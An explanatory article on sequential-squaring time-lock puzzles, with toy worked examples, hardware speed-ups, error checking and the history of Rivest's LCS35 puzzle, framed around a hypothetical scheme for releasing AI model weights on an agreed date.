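# Sequential-squaring time-lock puzzles and how early custom hardware can open them

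## What a time lock on AI weights is meant to guarantee

A time-lock puzzle is a mathematical problem that takes a chosen number of consecutive steps to solve and whose answer yields a cryptographic key. Someone who wants a file to stay closed for ten years encrypts it, hides the key behind a puzzle that should take a computer ten years to solve, and gives both to the future reader. No third party has to keep anything safe in the meantime. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) sets out the standard design, in which each step squares a large number. Most proposed uses are modest, such as the delayed cryptocurrency payments and sealed-bid auctions mentioned in *Protect now, reveal later* (2025), a Bentham's Gaze post on research into such puzzles.

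A far more ambitious use would be to lock up the weights of an advanced AI model. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, explains, following Nevo and colleagues, that weights deserve special protection because they condense the computing, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, and because in some cases whoever obtains them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The holder still needs suitable computers but does not need the developer's permission, and nobody can take back a copied file.

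### Access that nobody can revoke

Customers of a closed model do not have the weights, so they send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can stop replying, by choice or on its government's orders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, took the episode as evidence that allied users "can lose access to a frontier model overnight". Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic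 would restore access from the next day, nineteen days after the order. A foreign ministry or a bank that had built its work around the model would have had no say in how long the gap lasted. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects access to the best models to become "scarce and selective" in general.

A country in that position can try to build its own model or ask for the weights of an existing one. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build their own by pooling their computing power and talent, though keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers sharing weights within a US-led alliance of states and companies. With good enough security, the alliance could transfer its model's weights to licensed bodies in each member country, which would then run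 the model there. But such a transfer gives away the developer's whole advantage on the first day.

A time lock separates having the file from being able to read it. Call the party that hands over the encrypted weights the supplier, the party promised access the recipient, and the date on which they intend the weights to become readable the agreed date. The recipient stores the file on its own territory from the start, so a later change of government or of mood on the supplier's side cannot cut it off. The supplier remains the only one able to use the model until the agreed date, and so keeps its lead, at least as far as that model goes. (The lock does nothing for the recipient before then. In June 2026 locked weights would have helped only a customer whose agreed date had already passed.)

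*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from GovAI, lists cooperation on AI governance among the reasons a leading state might have for sharing, along with economic growth and technological self-determination in poorer countries. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives an example of a more explicit exchange, in which the United States gives competitor states certain narrow, defensive AI models, and they credibly commit to stop some high-risk development and not to steal American model weights.

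An exchange of that kind needs a promise that survives a change in the balance of power, and such promises are hard to make. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They worry that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has since made much richer and stronger. One remedy they explore is escrow, in which the United States would place money, assets or computing power with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. But if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed schedule, they note, an aggressive state can wait for it and then attack, and a state with powerful AI might simply take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest discuss neither weights nor time locks, but locked weights would avoid both problems, because the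 recipient would hold them from the first day and no third party would hold anything the supplier could reclaim.

A search found no published proposal to put model weights behind a time-lock puzzle, so the arrangement described here is hypothetical, as are its supplier and recipient. Some published ideas are similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and the model stays unusable outside authorised environments unless an oversight body grants a key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes weights that only certain chips can decrypt, and warns that without substantial hardening an attacker could physically extract the secret key from a chip. In both schemes, someone or some device holds the key throughout. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration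 Among Competing Parties* (2016) is closer, because it uses time-lock puzzles to delay what rival collaborators receive from a joint computation. However, it is about pooling data, and the delay protects a competitor's head start rather than a state's.

### Sending a message into the future

The general problem predates the AI case by three decades. In *Timed-Release Crypto*, Timothy May (1993) asked the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, how one might send an encrypted message into the future. He was mainly interested in sending money, for example to people who had paid to be frozen after death and might later be revived. But his list of uses also includes a software publisher who seals source code and agrees to release it in ten years, which is probably the nearest ancestor of time-locked weights. May noted that the publisher might lie about what was in the package,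 and the same problem arises with AI weights.

May's solution relied on people to hold the key. The encrypted message circulates openly, while the sender splits the key into pieces and pays several independent escrow agents to hold one each until the release date. Any five of eight pieces, for example, could be enough to rebuild the key. The agents do not know what they are guarding, and rating services send them dummy messages to catch any who peek. Two years later, in *Timed-release crypto and information economics* (1995), May called the proposal "more conceptual than practical".

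Rivest and colleagues took up May's question and saw two approaches. One is to trust agents, as May did, but in their improved version the agents don't store anything for users. Instead, each agent publishes a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour, and users encrypt their key pieces so that a particular future secret will open them. This approach works today. Melissaris and Romailler (2025), in *Timelock Encryption*, a talk hosted by the US standards agency NIST, presented a system that runs on the League of Entropy, a network whose members jointly publish random values. The other approach is to use a calculation that takes a long time.

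Agents can release a key at the agreed hour, and Rivest and colleagues recommend them where precise timing is essential. But the message will open early if enough agents collude, and never if too many disappear or refuse. That risk is tolerable for a sealed-bid auction. With the weights of a leading AI model, one state might want them early and another might come to regret having promised them, so both have a reason to bribe, threaten or hack the agents, and it is not obvious where to find eight that neither state could reach. A puzzle has no agents to pressure, but when it opens depends on how fast somebody's computer is.

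### Why a short key does not work

Rivest and colleagues describe and reject the most obvious puzzle, a file encrypted with a key short enough for a computer to find by brute force, which means trying every possible key. Whoever locks the file chooses the key length so that the search takes as long as the file should stay closed. If a machine tries *S* keys per second and the file should stay closed for *T* seconds, the machine tries *ST* keys in that time. On average a search succeeds halfway through, so there should be 2*ST* possible keys, and the key needs log₂(2*ST*) bits. At a million keys per second, a one-year lock needs a key of about 46 bits.

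A solver with a thousand machines can give each one a thousandth of the possible keys. No machine has to wait for another, so the year shrinks to about nine hours. *N* machines search *N* times as fast, so the lock mainly holds back solvers who can't afford many machines. A large speed-up doesn't even require a data centre. In *Time-lock encryption*, a long survey of the subject, Gwern reports that an outdated graphics chip in his laptop searched for Bitcoin hashes more than a thousand times as fast as the main processor.

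The other defect is that the search time depends on luck. The year in the example is only an average. A single machine has about one chance in twenty of finding the right key in the first five or six weeks, and it could just as easily need nearly two years. Gwern notes that requiring many short keys instead of one, for instance a hundred, reduces the role of luck, because a hundred lucky searches in a row are very unlikely, but the thousand machines remain as effective as before.

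### Steps that must wait for each other

The designer needs a calculation in which every step requires the result of the step before. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* compares it to following a chain of pointers. Each pointer gives the location of the next, and the last gives the location of the answer. A second reader cannot start in the middle, because that location is not yet known. Rivest and colleagues made the same point with the comparison "two women can't have a baby in 4.5 months". Their chain consists of repeated squarings, and the next section gives the mathematics. The supplier encrypts the weights in the ordinary way with a key far too long to guess and puts only this key behind the puzzle, so one puzzle is enough for a file of any size.

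The time a computer needs to finish such a chain depends on its latency, not its throughput. Latency is the time one squaring takes from start to end. Throughput is the number of squarings a machine completes per second when it works on many at once. A chip that needs a millionth of a second per squaring and can run a thousand of them side by side has a throughput of a billion squarings per second. But on a single chain of a trillion squarings, it can use only one of its thousand units, so the job takes a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Halving the latency would halve that time, while adding more such chips would not reduce it.

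Latency depends on the kind of chip. A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, can run any program, but this flexibility slows it down because it must break the squaring of a very long number into many small general-purpose instructions. A graphics chip, or GPU, has hundreds or thousands of small processors that work in parallel, which helps greatly with brute force but little with a chain of sequential squarings. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture, so the whole device can temporarily be dedicated to squaring. An ASIC, or custom chip, has circuits fixed at the factory for one task. It takes longer and costs more to develop than an FPGA design, but it is usually faster because it doesn't need the switches that make an FPGA adjustable.

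So money can still help a solver. Rivest and colleagues knew of no obvious way to parallelize the chain of squarings to any large degree, but they granted that a small amount of parallel work might be possible within each squaring, and that a fast computer would finish sooner than a slow one. A rich solver may therefore open the puzzle much sooner by using one exceptionally fast chip, though a warehouse of ordinary computers would not help.

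### Work, not dates

A time-lock puzzle fixes the amount of work needed to open it, so predicting the opening date requires assumptions about who will do the work, on what machine, and when they will start. Rivest and colleagues give the example of a ten-year puzzle that sits untouched for five years. Its solution arrives fifteen years after the puzzle was made, or perhaps a little sooner if computers have improved. A recipient that wants its weights on the agreed date therefore has to start a machine on the day of the handover and keep it running for years, on a problem whose answer it may never need if the supplier sends the key as promised. In 1996, Rivest and colleagues thought the method was perhaps best suited to puzzles that take less than a month, whereas an agreement about AI weights would presumably require puzzles that take years.

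If the solver is slower than the designer expected, the recipient waits past the agreed date, and if it is faster, the supplier's lead ends early. Both errors come from the designer's forecast of solving speed. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) lists the need to estimate future puzzle-solving power, including how much the market will invest in it, among the inherent difficulties of the approach. The dangerous case for the supplier is a recipient with the budget of a state, because it can commission hardware that nobody sells.

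Rivest and colleagues were fairly relaxed about wealthy solvers. They reasoned that the time to a solution depends on the speed of single computers, not on a solver's total budget, and that the speed of consumer hardware is "within a small constant factor" of what large intelligence organisations have. Their 1996 paper gives no measurement of that factor. If it is two, a ten-year lock opens after five years, and a careful supplier can allow for that. If it is a hundred, the lock opens in about five weeks. Gwern doubted the claim because squaring looks simple enough to build directly into a chip. LCS35, the 35-year puzzle that Rivest set in 1999, was solved after twenty years.

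## Building the lock by repeated squaring

The chain that Rivest and colleagues designed needs only school arithmetic on very large numbers. The solver squares a starting number, divides by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder. Each round is one squaring. The modulus is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can calculate the end of the chain directly. The supplier depends on this shortcut, because otherwise it would have to do all the squarings itself before handing anything over.

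Other long chains are easy to find but lack the shortcut. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest mentioned applying a hash function over and over. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that anyone can repeat but nobody knows how to predict. The supplier of such a chain would have to do as much hashing as the recipient. According to *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (Sayadi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Mahmoody and colleagues proved that puzzles built only from an idealised hash function cannot avoid this problem, because solving one in parallel never has to take longer than the total work of making it.

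### The supplier's steps

Applied to model weights, the 1996 recipe runs as follows. "Mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*.

1. The supplier picks two large primes, *p* and *q*, at random and multiplies them to get the modulus *n* = *pq*. In LCS35 each prime has about 1,024 bits, so *n* has more than 600 decimal digits.
2. It computes φ(*n*) = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which it needs for the shortcut.
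3. It sets the number of squarings, *t* = *T* × *S*, where *T* is the number of seconds the lock should last and *S* is the number of squarings per second it expects the solver to manage.
4. It encrypts the weights with an ordinary cipher and a random key *K*.
5. It picks a starting number *a* between 1 and *n* and computes *b* = *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, the number at the end of the chain.
6. It adds *b* to the key and publishes the result, *K* + *b* mod *n*, together with *n*, *a*, *t* and the encrypted weights.
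7. It erases *p*, *q* and everything else it computed along the way.

Each squaring doubles the exponent, giving *a*, *a*^2, *a*^4, *a*^8 and so on, so after *t* squarings the exponent is 2^*t*. The recipient squares *t* times to get *b*, then subtracts *b* from the published number to recover *K*. For a ten-year lock and a solver that does a million squarings per second, *t* is about 315 trillion. The reference speed *S* is a guess about future machines, and for LCS35 Rivest raised it year by year to allow for faster computers.

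The supplier puts only the key behind the puzzle because *b*, which is always smaller than *n*, can mask a key of a few hundred bits but not a terabyte file. Rivest and colleagues recommended a key of at least 160 bits. The puzzle is less than a kilobyte, and a model ten times as large needs no extra squarings. Once the recipient has *K*, many machines can decrypt different parts of the file at the same time.

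*Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule* (Rivest, 1999) combines a short message directly with the last number in the chain, so LCS35 had no separate file. It uses exclusive-or instead of addition. Exclusive-or flips each bit of the message where the other number has a 1, and repeating the operation restores the message. The program stops with an error if the message is too long for the modulus, so model weights would need the 1996 version with its separate key.

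### A lock small enough to open by hand

Rivest illustrated the LCS35 chain with a tiny example, which a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street reproduces. The primes are 11 and 23, so *n* = 253. The starting number is 2 and *t* = 10.

| Squaring | Calculation | Remainder mod 253 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
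| 6 | 81 × 81 = 6,561 | 236 |
| 7 | 236 × 236 = 55,696 | 36 |
| 8 | 36 × 36 = 1,296 | 31 |
| 9 | 31 × 31 = 961 | 202 |
| 10 | 202 × 202 = 40,804 | 71 |

So *b* = 71. Suppose the key is 200. The supplier adds 71 to get 271, divides by 253, and publishes the remainder, 18. The recipient works through the table, subtracts 71 from 18 to get −53, adds 253 because the result is negative, and recovers 200.

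Taking the remainder at every step keeps the numbers short. Without it, the number of digits would double each time, and after 300 squarings the result would have more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### The trapdoor

The supplier reaches 71 another way, using Euler's theorem that *a*^φ(*n*) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* if *a* and *n* have no common factor greater than 1. Multiplying by *a* another φ(*n*) times therefore doesn't change the remainder, so the supplier can drop every multiple of φ(*n*) from the exponent.

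In the example, φ(253) = 10 × 22 = 220. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024, and 1,024 = 4 × 220 + 144. So 2^1,024 and 2^144 leave the same remainder mod 253, and the supplier only has to compute the smaller power. Since 144 = 128 + 16, it can multiply the remainders of 2^128 and 2^16, which are 36 and 9 (the seventh and fourth in the table). Their product is 324, and 324 − 253 = 71.

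That takes seven squarings and one multiplication instead of ten squarings. The gain is tiny here but grows with *t*, because the reduced exponent stays below 220 however long the chain is. For a chain of a million squarings, 2^1,000,000 mod 220 is 56, and 2^56 mod 253 is 163. The supplier can work this out on paper in a few minutes.

With numbers of realistic size, the supplier computes *e* = 2^*t* mod φ(*n*) and then *b* = *a*^*e* mod *n*, each in one line of Rivest's program. The first computation takes a few dozen steps, because the supplier can reach the exponent *t* by repeated doubling. The second takes roughly 3,000 multiplications for a 2,048-bit modulus. Rivest assumed that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings per second, so this is about one second of work. The solver of LCS35 needed 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Doubling *t* doubles the solver's work and adds about one step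 to the supplier's.

An outsider cannot take this route without φ(*n*), and finding φ(*n*) is as hard as finding the primes. Someone who learned that φ(253) = 220, for example, could compute *p* + *q* = 253 − 220 + 1 = 34, and the only two numbers with sum 34 and product 253 are 11 and 23. With a 2,048-bit modulus, Rivest and colleagues judged factoring far less efficient than doing the squarings, provided the primes are large enough. Using the unreduced exponent saves no squarings either, because the standard method of raising a number to a power needs one squaring for each binary digit of the exponent. For LCS35, the exponent has almost 80 trillion binary digits, or about ten terabytes.

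Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, in *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, likewise know of no method except step-by-step squaring for someone without the trapdoor. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) notes that nobody has proved a faster method impossible, so the need for step-by-step squaring remains an assumption.

The toy lock has a shortcut that doesn't require knowing the primes. Its twentieth squaring gives 163 and its twenty-first gives 4 again, so the chain repeats from there. A solver who noticed this could skip the rest of a million-step chain. Rivest and colleagues mention that the supplier can rule out short loops by choosing *p*, *q* and *a* carefully, but they thought this "probably overkill" because random choices of the proper size avoid such loops with overwhelming probability.

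### Where more hardware helps

Extra computers cannot speed up the chain, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. In the example, the sixth squaring starts with 81, and nobody without the trapdoor knows that number until someone has done the first five. Guessing it is feasible among 253 possibilities but not among 2^2,048.

Much of the work within a single squaring can be done in parallel. Long multiplication breaks a big product into many small ones, and a computer does the same with groups of bits. One FPGA design that Jane Street describes splits a 1,024-bit number into 64 words of 16 bits each. Multiplying each word by every word, including itself, gives 4,096 small products, but in a squaring nearly half are duplicates (the third word times the fifth equals the fifth times the third), so 2,080 remain. None of these depends on another, so a chip with enough small multipliers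 can compute them all at once.

The chip then adds the products, and carrying slows this down. In 999 + 1 the carry travels through every digit before the answer is final, and in a sum of 2,048 bits it can travel much further. The design gives each word a spare bit, so a carry moves only to the neighbouring word and the chip can put off the rest of the carrying.

A chip can also do the work of reducing each square by the modulus in parallel. The designer computes the remainder of each high power of two in advance and stores the results in a table. For *n* = 253, the table would list 3 for 256 and 12 for 1,024. The eighth squaring in the example gives 1,296, which is 1,024 + 256 + 16. Its remainder is therefore 12 + 3 + 16 = 31, and no division is needed. The chip can look up all the entries at once and add them. *Bipartite Modular Multiplication* describes a different method, which splits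 one of the two factors into an upper and a lower part and processes both at the same time, potentially doubling the speed.

Ordinary computers gain little from any of this. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (Wired, 2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot, the Belgian programmer who solved LCS35 first, used a single core of his home computer. His processor finished each squaring in a little over a millionth of a second. To split that work, several cores would have to exchange results many times during each squaring, and *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Åberg, 2019) points out that processors cannot synchronise their threads fast enough. Special hardware can split the work because its small multipliers sit on one chip with direct wires between them.

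### Moving a half-finished chain

To continue a chain, a solver needs only the latest remainder and the number of squarings so far. In the example, someone who reads "6 squarings, 236" can finish the chain without having seen the first five rows. For a 2,048-bit modulus, the remainder takes up 256 bytes and would fit on a sheet of paper. The remainder is the same whatever machine computes it, so a recipient can start on an office computer, move to an FPGA when one is ready and later to a custom chip, without losing any work.

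Suppose a lock takes *T* years to open at the reference speed. If the recipient computes at that speed for *s* years and then moves the chain to a machine *r* times as fast, the lock opens after *s* + (*T* − *s*)/*r* years. For example, if the chain of a ten-year lock moves after four years to a machine ten times as fast, the lock opens after 4 + 6/10 = 4.6 years. If the recipient had waited for the fast machine before starting, the lock would have opened after 5 years, so the four years of ordinary computing brought the opening forward by less than five months.

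This arithmetic shows that a fast chip speeds up all the remaining squarings even if it arrives late, so a supplier shouldn't be reassured when the recipient starts on slow equipment.

The remainder is equally useful to anyone else who obtains it. Fabrot told only very close friends about his attempt because he feared that somebody with a faster processor would overtake him. A rival would have had to start from the beginning, but a copy of Fabrot's latest remainder would have let them skip years of work. For locked weights, a spy who copied the encrypted file and the recipient's latest remainder would be as close to opening the lock as the recipient.

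Rivest's next puzzle, CSAIL2019, formally allows this kind of handover. He published it after LCS35 was solved, and it requires 2^56 squarings with a 3,072-bit modulus. ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that he also accepts "milestone" results for 2^28, 2^29 and so on, up to 2^55 squarings. These all lie on the same chain, so later teams can start from any published milestone, the last of which is exactly halfway. He asks anyone who submits a milestone to include an argument that it is correct, since an error would waste the work of everyone who builds on it.

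### Keeping a long run free of errors

A single wrong bit makes every later result wrong, and the wrong numbers don't look suspicious. If the machine in the example writes 237 instead of 236 at the sixth squaring, it continues with 3, 9 and 81 and ends at 236 instead of 71. The recipient then computes the key as 35 instead of 200.

The recipient would notice at the end, because the weights would decrypt to nonsense, but it would not know in which year the mistake happened. (Rivest did give LCS35 solvers a way to confirm success. The hidden message includes a number from which they can compute one of the primes, and with the primes they can check the whole chain through the trapdoor.)

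The first safeguard is to save the remainder regularly. Sophos noted in an article on LCS35 that without good backups, any glitch or outage sends the solver back to the start. Fabrot's computer stopped for holidays and power cuts and then resumed. Saving one remainder per hour for ten years takes only about 22 megabytes. But a backup made after an unnoticed error is worthless, so the solver also needs a way to check the saved values.

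Errors are common enough to matter. GIMPS, a volunteer project that searches for giant primes, tests its candidates with long chains of squarings. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* gives an error rate of around 1.5% for older tests in which the software reported no serious error, and about 50% for those in which it did. A test can take up to a month. If a ten-year chain were like 120 such tests in a row, each with a 1.5% chance of a silent error, it would have about a five in six chance of going wrong. That is probably too pessimistic for a time-lock puzzle, because GIMPS relies on volunteers' home computers and works with numbers tens of millions of bits long, which use far more memory than a puzzle's 2,048-bit numbers.

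In his 1999 description of LCS35, Rivest recommends a check devised by Adi Shamir. The solver picks a small prime *c* of about 50 bits and does all the squarings modulo *c* × *n* instead of *n*. Dividing the result by *n* at any point still gives the correct remainder mod *n* if the squarings were done correctly. Dividing it by *c* gives a second remainder, and because the solver knows that *c* is prime, it has a trapdoor for calculating the correct value of that remainder at once.

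If *c* = 7 in the example, the modulus becomes 1,771 and the sixth squaring gives 1,248. Dividing 1,248 by 253 leaves 236, as before, and dividing it by 7 leaves 2. The solver can confirm the 2 independently. The exponent after six squarings is 64, which is 4 mod 6 (because *c* − 1 = 6), and 2^4 = 16 leaves 2 when divided by 7. If the machine had written 1,249 by mistake, the remainder would have been 3. A random error goes undetected one time in seven here, and about once in 10^15 with a 50-bit prime, which makes the modulus about 2% longer.

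Fabrot (2019), in the same discussion as Åberg, wrote that he knew the puzzle allowed such checks but "didn't bother implementing that". He tested his code on smaller parameters and ran a second, delayed computation to compare with the first. The comparison found no errors. A full second run requires a second machine but hardly any extra time, and comparing saved values shows roughly where two runs diverge. But if both machines have the same design fault, they may make the same mistake and agree. This is a serious concern for a recipient that builds its own chips, because nobody else will have tested them. Using a different small prime in each run would help, since the two machines would then be working on different numbers.

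GIMPS now uses a method that needs less computation, which Robert Gerbicz proposed in 2017. Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking* describes it for prime tests, but the identity behind it holds for any chain of squarings. The solver keeps a running product of every *L*-th number in the chain. Squaring that product *L* times moves each factor *L* places along the chain, so multiplying the result by the starting number must give the next running product.

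With *L* = 2 and the chain above, the product of the starting number and the second remainder is 2 × 16 = 32. The fourth remainder is 9, so the next running product is 32 × 9 = 288, or 35 mod 253. To check it, the solver squares 32 twice, getting 12 and then 144, and multiplies by 2, which again gives 288, or 35. With *L* = 2,000, the solver checks once every four million squarings, or about every five seconds at Fabrot's speed. If the numbers disagree, it goes back to the last good value. The method adds about 0.1% to the running time. GIMPS considers the results more than 99.999% reliable, but notes that the method doesn't protect against faulty programs or forgery.

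Forgery matters when one party runs the chain for another, such as a contractor working for a government. Hoffmann and colleagues explain a method, found by Krzysztof Pietrzak, that lets the client check the result much faster than by repeating the whole calculation. Suppose the contractor claims that ten squarings lead from 2 to 71. It must also reveal the midpoint, 81, which splits the claim into two claims of five squarings each, from 2 to 81 and from 81 to 71. The client picks a random number, say 3, and uses it to merge the two claims into one. Five squarings should now lead from 2^3 × 81 to 81^3 × 71, which is from 142 to 144. If either original claim was false, the merged one is almost certainly false too, provided the modulus is large enough and its primes are suitable. The two sides keep halving the chain this way until one squaring is left, which the client checks itself. A chain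 as long as LCS35 takes about 47 rounds.

In GIMPS, checking such a proof is more than a hundred times faster than repeating the computation. But in many settings a contractor who knows the trapdoor can make convincing proofs of false claims, so the client should not accept a proof from anyone who might have kept the primes.

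## Setting the number of squarings, and how LCS35 missed its date

The supplier cannot change *t* after handing over the puzzle. The formula *t* = *T* × *S* uses a single speed, but a solver will replace its machine during a lock of many years, so the supplier has to guess a speed for each year and add up the squarings.

If the solver does *A* squarings in the first year and its speed grows by a fraction *g* each year, it does *A*(1 + *g*) squarings in the second year, *A*(1 + *g*)^2 in the third, and so on. Over *T* years this comes to

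*t* = *A* × ((1 + *g*)^*T* − 1) / *g*.

At 20% annual growth, a three-year lock needs 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 = 3.64 times the first year's squarings, and a thirty-year lock needs almost 1,200 times. Raising the growth rate to 25% adds about 5% to the squarings for the three-year lock but almost triples them for the thirty-year lock.

Rivest did this calculation for LCS35 and published the program he used, so anyone can compare his forecast with the machines that later solved the puzzle.

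### The forecast of 1999

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule of historic computing objects. The capsule was to stay closed for another 35 years unless someone solved Rivest's puzzle first, so he needed a puzzle that would take 35 years to solve. In his 2019 talk, Rivest said he started from a speed of 3,000 squarings per second "using Java". He first called this figure measured, then corrected that to "estimated".

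He based his estimate of how fast computing speed would grow on the 1997 edition of a roadmap from SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers. The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* quotes his reasoning. He expected chip speeds to rise about 13-fold by 2012, when processors would run at about 10 GHz, or ten billion elementary steps (clock cycles) per second. He thought progress would be harder after that, but that chips might become another five times faster by 2034.

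Rivest (1999) turned these two factors into growth rates of 22.04% a year up to 2012 and 7.5% a year afterwards. His program starts with 3,000 squarings per second for 31,536,000 seconds, which makes 94,608,000,000 squarings in 1999. It raises this number year by year and adds up the 35 years from 1999 to 2033. The total is *t* = 79,685,186,856,218, or about 842 times the first year's work. Running the same sum year by year gives the schedule that a solver would have followed under the forecast:

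| Year | Forecast squarings per second | Share of *t* done by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 2005 | 9,900 | 1.6% |
| 2012 | 40,000 | 8% |
| 2016 | 61,000 | 17% |
| 2019 | 75,000 | 25% |
| 2025 | 116,000 | 48% |
| 2033 | 207,000 | 100% |

The schedule is for a solver who buys the fastest available computer every year. Someone who kept the 1999 machine, which did 3,000 squarings per second, would have needed 842 years. The allowance for faster computers made the chain 24 times as long as that machine could have finished in 35 years. Without this allowance, the home computer that eventually solved the puzzle would have needed about seven weeks.

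More than half of the work falls in the last eight years. *This MIT puzzle was believed to be unsolvable for 35 years* (2019), a Boston.com article, quotes Rivest as saying at the time, "Most of the work will really be done in the last few years". A late start therefore delays the finish only slightly. If the forecast had been right, a solver who began at the start of 2016 and upgraded every year would have finished in 2035, less than two years after one who began in 1999.

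Rivest scaled the number of squarings per second directly with chip speed, in effect assuming that a squaring would always take the same number of clock cycles. He did not allow for better software, processors that do more in each cycle, or a solver who uses custom hardware instead of ordinary processors.

### Two solutions in four weeks

Bernard Fabrot came across the puzzle in late 2014 according to Boston.com, or in 2015 according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. He worked out that a computer of the time could solve it in a few years. In 2015 he bought a new Intel Core i7-6700 processor and had one of its cores do the squarings in the background while he used the computer for his job. His program was a few lines of code that called GMP, a free software library for arithmetic with very large numbers. He finished on 15 April 2019, and the hidden message began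 "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!".

Sources differ slightly on how long he took. Rivest's slides for the ceremony at which MIT opened the capsule, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), give three years and three months. *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the announcement from LCS's successor, MIT CSAIL, gives three and a half years. The longer figure may include holidays and power cuts, when the computer was off. Dividing each time by *t* gives 1.29 microseconds per squaring for the shorter figure and 1.39 for the longer.

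Fabrot also reported a speed of about 22 minutes per billion squarings, which is 1.32 microseconds per squaring, or roughly 758,000 squarings per second. At this rate, the whole chain takes 3.3 years.

The second solution came from Cryptophage, a collaboration between the company Supranational, Sabancı University in Turkey, and two blockchain organisations, the Ethereum Foundation and Protocol Labs. Simon Peffers, a former Intel engineer, led the group, which was studying verifiable delay functions. These are slow sequential calculations whose results anyone can check quickly, and blockchain developers are interested in using them to generate random numbers that nobody can manipulate. The group came across LCS35 during this research and used it as a test.

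They ran the squarings on a Xilinx VU9P FPGA, using a method designed by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University. The run began in mid-March 2019 and ended on 10 May. The Register put its length at 61 days, or 66 nanoseconds per squaring, which is about 15 million squarings per second. In a reply to Fabrot on GMP's mailing list, Laurent Desnogues cited 70 nanoseconds from the group's website. At that speed the chain would take 65 days, fairly close to The Register's figure.

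Fabrot wrote to MIT on 16 April, and Cryptophage wrote on 17 April. Rivest called the timing "an astonishing coincidence". A third team, according to Fabrot, said it was 75% of the way through. It was building a custom chip and using an FPGA to check the design.

### How much faster than the forecast

The speed advantage, *r*, is the solver's speed divided by the reference speed, which for LCS35 is Rivest's forecast for that year. Fabrot did most of his computing from 2016 on, when the forecast was about 61,000 squarings per second, so his advantage was roughly 13. He kept the same processor until the end while the forecast rose, so by 2019 his advantage had shrunk to about 10. Cryptophage's advantage over the 2019 forecast was about 200.

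ScienceBlogs (2019) reprints a third measurement, from a February 2017 comment by a reader of Klaus Schmeh's cryptography blog who used the name YuL. In a quick test on a home computer, the first 2^30 squarings, a little over a billion, took 28 minutes and 17 seconds. YuL concluded that the whole puzzle would take four years on that machine.

| Solver | Time per squaring | Squarings per second | Rivest's forecast | Speed advantage | Time for the whole chain |
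|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuL's test, 2017 | 1.58 microseconds | 633,000 | 65,000 | 10 | 4.0 years |
| Fabrot, from 2016 | 1.32 microseconds | 758,000 | 61,000 | 13 | 3.3 years |
| Cryptophage, 2019 | 66 nanoseconds | 15,100,000 | 75,000 | 200 | 61 days |

YuL and Fabrot got similar results because they used similar processors, and both programs were simple. Neither needed an unusual computer or new mathematics. Anyone with a good home computer could have found in half an hour that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

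### Was the starting speed too low?

Java is an obvious possible cause of the error, because Java programs often run more slowly than the best alternatives. In 2015, Fabrot found that GMP was eight to ten times as fast as Java's built-in routines for large numbers. If the same had been true in 1999, a solver with better software could have started at 24,000 to 30,000 squarings per second, and Rivest's forecast would have been wrong by about a factor of ten from the start.

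Measurements on old hardware rule this out. At Fabrot's request, Torbjörn Granlund, GMP's lead developer, ran a test program on a Pentium 3 from late 1999 with an old version of GMP. Fabrot learned from him that the test took 6,352 seconds in its faster variant. The test probably consisted of 40 million squarings, which makes about 6,300 per second. (Fabrot mentioned both 40 million and 100 million when he circulated the program, but only 40 million fits the speed of his own run.)

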